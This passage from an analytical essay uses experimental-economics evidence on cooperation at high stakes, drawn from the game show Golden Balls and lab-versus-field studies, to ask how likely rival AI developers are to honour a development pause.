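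Several of these exceptions concern behaviour that an agreement between developers would depend on. Each developer would have to rely on its rivals before knowing what they would do, as senders and centipede players must. It might also have to accept a loss to punish a rival that broke the agreement, as people do when they reject an unfair offer. Kocher and colleagues themselves warned that it would be premature for experimental economists to neglect stake effects in general.

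### Extending the flat stretch to billions

The largest jackpot on *Golden Balls* was about £100,000, and £1 billion is 10,000 times that. The show's data are consistent with two very different predictions about cooperation at that sum.

Suppose 45 percent of people split a jackpot of £10,000. Van den Assem and colleagues could not rule out that splitting stops falling at about £1,500. If it does, 45 percent will also split £1 billion. But in their regression across all jackpots, splitting falls by about five percentage points each time the jackpot grows by a factor of about 2.7 (one log unit). Going from £10,000 to £1 billion takes 11.5 such steps, a fall of about 58 points, so splitting would reach zero before £1 billion.

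| Further fall per log unit | Share who split £1 billion, on a straight line | The same, on a probit curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% |
| 2 points | 22% | 24% |
| 5 points | 0% | 6% |

The straight line falls five percentage points per log unit, so it reaches zero cooperation at about £81 million. The probit curve, the kind van den Assem and colleagues fitted, flattens as it nears zero, so it predicts that a few people would still split at that stake.

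The show's results are little help in choosing between these rows. Judging by the brackets into which the researchers sorted the jackpots, a typical sum was about £3,600 for finalists who played for between £1,500 and £10,000, and about £26,000 for those who played for more. These sums are two log units apart, so if cooperation fell by five points per unit, the two groups would differ by ten points, which is about the margin of error for the comparison. A fall of two points per unit could easily go unnoticed on the show and still halve cooperation by the time stakes reached £1 billion.

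Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Levitt and List write a person's utility as

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

where W is the effect of an action a on her wealth and M is its moral cost or benefit to her. The stakes are v, the strength of the social norm against the action is n, and s is how closely others are watching. Because v appears in both parts, higher stakes raise the moral cost of defecting as well as the profit. People are more forgiving of shoplifting, Levitt and List point out, than of embezzling millions. They expect money to win out as stakes rise, but add that it need not, and mention a model of Ledyard's in which the two effects cancel.

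The plateau would end if the moral cost of defecting grew even slightly more slowly than the gain. Suppose the gain grows in proportion to the prize, while the moral cost grows with the prize to the power 0.9. Relative to the gain, the moral cost falls by only 17 percent between £1,500 and £10,000, but by a further 68 percent between £10,000 and £1 billion. Someone whose moral cost was three times the gain at £10,000 would therefore defect at £1 billion.

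For AI developers, the moral objection to pressing ahead might instead grow faster than the profit, because pressing ahead could endanger the public as well as take business from a rival. Nobody on a game show faced a choice like that, so we can't learn from the shows how much weight a developer would give to the public's safety.

### Billions as a share of income

The difference between £10,000 and £1 billion matters only if people respond to the absolute sum. If they judge the sum relative to their income, the billions that developers compete for may fall within the range of stakes in *Golden Balls*.

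The median jackpot of £4,300 was worth about 11 weeks of median British earnings, which were £397 a week. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. That figure is unconfirmed, but Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue works out to a similar annual rate. Eleven weeks of revenue at that rate is about $15 billion. The table converts other jackpots the same way.

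| Jackpot on *Golden Balls* | Weeks of median pay | The same number of weeks of $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| £500, up to which 73 percent split | 1.3 | $1.7 billion |
| £1,500, above which splitting may be flat | 3.8 | $5 billion |
| £4,300, the median | 10.8 | $15 billion |
| £100,150, the largest | 252 | $340 billion |

By this measure, a $1 billion temptation is small for a leading developer and is comparable to the jackpots that most finalists split. A $15 billion temptation is still well within the range of the show's jackpots. The optimist's argument would therefore be stronger without its third step, that absolute money is the right measure.

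But revenue is a poor stand-in for a person's income, because a developer owes much of its revenue to suppliers, while a worker can spend most of her pay on herself. Anthropic had no operating profit in the first half of 2026, so $15 billion can't be converted into weeks of income by that measure. Its revenue is also growing so fast that $15 billion could equal many fewer weeks of revenue after a year.

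The company's value may be a better measure, since it reflects what investors expect it to earn over its whole future. The nearest equivalent for a person is lifetime earnings. The $150 billion loss considered earlier was a tenth of Anthropic's value. A tenth of a 40-year career is four years' pay, or about £83,000 at the median British wage, without discounting future earnings. Very few finalists played for that much, so the show provides little evidence about temptations of that size, even if only the size of the stakes relative to earnings matters.

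A third possibility is that decision-makers compare a sum with others they have seen, as the "big peanuts" result suggests. Van den Assem and colleagues end their paper with a line attributed to the American senator Everett Dirksen: "a billion here, a billion there, pretty soon you're talking real money." An executive who has committed hundreds of billions to computing may readily accept the cost of a six-week delay because it seems minor, but would have no similar experience to compare with a lead that decided the whole race.

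### Deciding with other people's money

A chief executive who delays a model gives up revenue that investors were counting on, whereas a finalist who splits gives up newly won money that nobody else has a claim to. The investors may sell their shares or press for the executive's removal. If she owns 1 percent of the company, a $15 billion loss costs her $150 million and the other shareholders the rest. She may find restraint easier because others bear most of the cost, or harder because she feels she has no right to be generous with their money. Investors also influence who makes the decision. Levitt and List suggest that people who care strongly about others tend to stay out of financial markets and hire agents without such concerns to trade for them. A board can also deliberate for weeks, while a finalist has minutes. Levitt and List cite research suggesting that people act on emotion in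 "hot" decisions and may suppress their first reactions in "cold" ones. Deliberation could therefore weaken both greed and sympathy for a rival.

In the experiments described so far, one person made each choice, so none tests how a board would decide. There is some evidence about the people who sit on boards. Levitt and List describe a study by Ernst Fehr and John List in which chief executives in Costa Rica were considerably more trusting and trustworthy than students in a trust game. The executives may behave that way in everyday life, but they may also have cared more about how they looked to the experimenters, or the sums may have been too small for them to mind losing.

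Other research is consistent with the Costa Rican result. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) cites a review of 13 studies that compared professionals with students in standard laboratory games. The professionals behaved more as economic theory predicts than the students did in only one of the studies. Managers therefore don't seem to be unusually selfish as individuals, but the experiments did not have them make decisions with their shareholders' money.

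Restraint also has to last longer in a company than in an experiment. Levitt and List report that when Uri Gneezy and John List gave workers a surprise increase in pay, the workers put in considerably more effort for the first few hours, but no more than others over the following days. Grudges may also fade quickly. After American airlines cut pilots' pay, flights had more and longer delays for a week and then returned to normal. A developer might return a rival's goodwill and still lose interest before a six-month pause was over.

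### How often everyone holds back

Even if developers cooperated as often as the finalists did, they would rarely all do so at once. If each developer holds back with a probability of 52.8 percent, the share of finalists who split, and decides independently, two developers both hold back in 28 percent of cases (0.528 × 0.528). The table shows the same calculation for larger groups and for the lower rate at large jackpots.

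| Number of developers | All hold back, if each does so 53% of the time | All hold back, if each does so 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 20% |
| 3 | 15% | 9% |
| 4 | 8% | 4% |
| 5 | 4% | 2% |

Five developers would each have to be 87 percent likely to hold back for there to be an even chance that all of them did. Even if the cooperation rate stayed the same as the stakes rose to billions, a pause that depended on all five would still almost always fail.

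Independence is a reasonable assumption for *Golden Balls*, where the finalists' choices were almost unrelated. It may be too pessimistic for developers, who can see some of what their rivals do. If the five matched one another perfectly, they would all hold back 53 percent of the time and all press ahead the rest of the time. The number of developers would then make no difference. So with the same individual rate, the chance of a complete pause can be anywhere from 4 to 53 percent, depending on how closely developers follow one another. (It could be lower still if some developers held back only when others did not.)

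A pause may also be worthwhile even if not every company joins. If the five companies chose independently and each held back at the finalists' rate, at least four would hold back 22 percent of the time. If only four did, the benefit would depend on which company kept going. A company far behind the leaders might not matter for years, while one at the front could take the others' customers and put pressure on them to resume.

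The calculation covers a single decision, but developers would have to keep deciding to honour a pause. Suppose each of the five is 95 percent likely to keep its word each month, with every month independent of the last. That is far more reliable than any group of contestants, yet the chance that all five keep their word for a year is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 percent. In practice the months wouldn't be independent. A developer that has kept its word for half a year probably takes the promise seriously, but one that sees a rival break the pause may break it too.

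### Laboratory behaviour and behaviour elsewhere

Economists have argued about whether such experiments reveal much about life outside the laboratory. Levitt and List name five influences, besides monetary gain, that can differ between the laboratory and life outside it: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes.

They particularly emphasize scrutiny. In one dictator game, 46 percent of people gave away at least $3 of $10 under ordinary conditions, but only 16 percent did when the experimenters could not tell who had given what. Later experiments cast doubt on this result. In another dictator game, a picture of a pair of eyes on the computer screen raised the share who gave anything from 55 to 88 percent.

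Levitt and List also describe a British fruit farm where pickers' pay depended on their output relative to one another, so anyone who worked harder lowered the others' pay. This gave the pickers a reason to agree, at least tacitly, to hold back. They took the harm to their colleagues into account only when those colleagues could see how much they picked. The sports-card traders mentioned earlier behaved similarly in their normal market. They gave better cards to buyers who paid more, but only when the buyer could have the quality checked and might come back.

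If developers behave like the fruit pickers, they will hold back most on what their rivals can observe, such as releasing models, and least on research inside the company.

Context can matter as much as scrutiny, and experimenters control only part of it. People defect at very different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether the experimenter calls it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. The Orma of Kenya likened a public goods game to the *harambee*, a collection from households for a new road or school, and gave generously. An executive who thinks of AI development as a race has a very different precedent in mind when deciding whether to cooperate.

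Laboratory experiments may also understate cooperation, and Levitt and List don't claim that they always exaggerate it. Participants are usually strangers who can't talk freely or expect to meet again, which may make them cooperate less. The heads of AI companies know of one another, negotiate in public and will deal with one another for years.

Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, reply that evidence from the field has the same weakness. They write any outcome Y, such as the rate of cooperation, as a function of everything that affects it:

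Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

Let X₁ be the stakes, and let the other Xs include who is deciding, who is watching and how many parties there are. The effect of the stakes is the same in every setting only if it can be separated from the rest, so that

Y = φ(X₁) + g(X₂, …, X_N)

Under this condition, replacing contestants with companies would raise or lower cooperation by the same amount at every level of stakes. The condition fails if, for example, investors tolerate a delay that costs $100 million but reject one that costs $15 billion. A field study has no advantage over a laboratory experiment here, because a sports-card market differs from an AI company as much as a laboratory does. Falk and Heckman conclude that researchers need a model of how two settings differ to apply a result from one to the other.

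Falk and Heckman are less convincing about stakes. They note that the effects of stakes are mixed and cite the Russian workers who kept repaying generous wages. They ask how often people make decisions involving a month's income, and suggest that small stakes may represent daily life better than large ones. This is a fair defence of ordinary experiments, but it doesn't help with developers, whose most important decisions are rare and have enormous stakes. They advise anyone who cares about stakes to run experiments that vary them, but no one can afford to do that with billions at stake.

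The economist Colin Camerer answered Levitt and List differently. In Kessler and Vesterlund's summary, he argued that the features Levitt and List name matter less than the pair suggest, and that there is no evidence that experiments designed to resemble a particular setting fail to predict behaviour there. He also argued that experiments on general principles need not predict behaviour in any particular place. Kessler and Vesterlund disagree with this last point, because a general principle should hold elsewhere too. They propose that the size of an effect may not carry over, but its direction should if the effect always runs the same way and nothing about the new setting reverses it.

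Levitt and List accept that the direction of an effect probably carries over, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. But knowing the direction does little to predict what developers will do. If higher stakes never increase cooperation, the rate at £1 billion could still be 45 percent or close to zero, and the optimist's argument depends on which it is.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested whether the same people behave alike inside and outside the laboratory. Participants came in on three days of one week. They first reported how often they had done things such as giving money to charity, then played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. As they left on the third day, the researchers staged a situation in which they could help someone or give money. Their choices in the games poorly explained both how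 they acted in that situation and the good deeds they had reported. Of the earlier comparisons that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list, seven found a relationship, five found none and 14 found one for some measures only. The researchers suspect that studies with positive results are more likely to be published.

Even if a person's choices in a game only weakly predict her behaviour elsewhere, the estimated average effect of stakes can still be right, because individual differences can cancel out in a large group. Those differences won't cancel out among five companies, and even a reliable average would leave a great deal of doubt about what any one of them would do.

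In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List conclude that researchers need to run more field experiments linking the laboratory to the settings they care about before anyone can draw strong conclusions about whether laboratory results generalize. For AI developers, one such experiment could have management teams from rival companies play a social dilemma against each other, using their employers' money at several levels of stakes. The sums would be far below $15 billion, but the results could show whether companies respond to rising stakes as individuals do.
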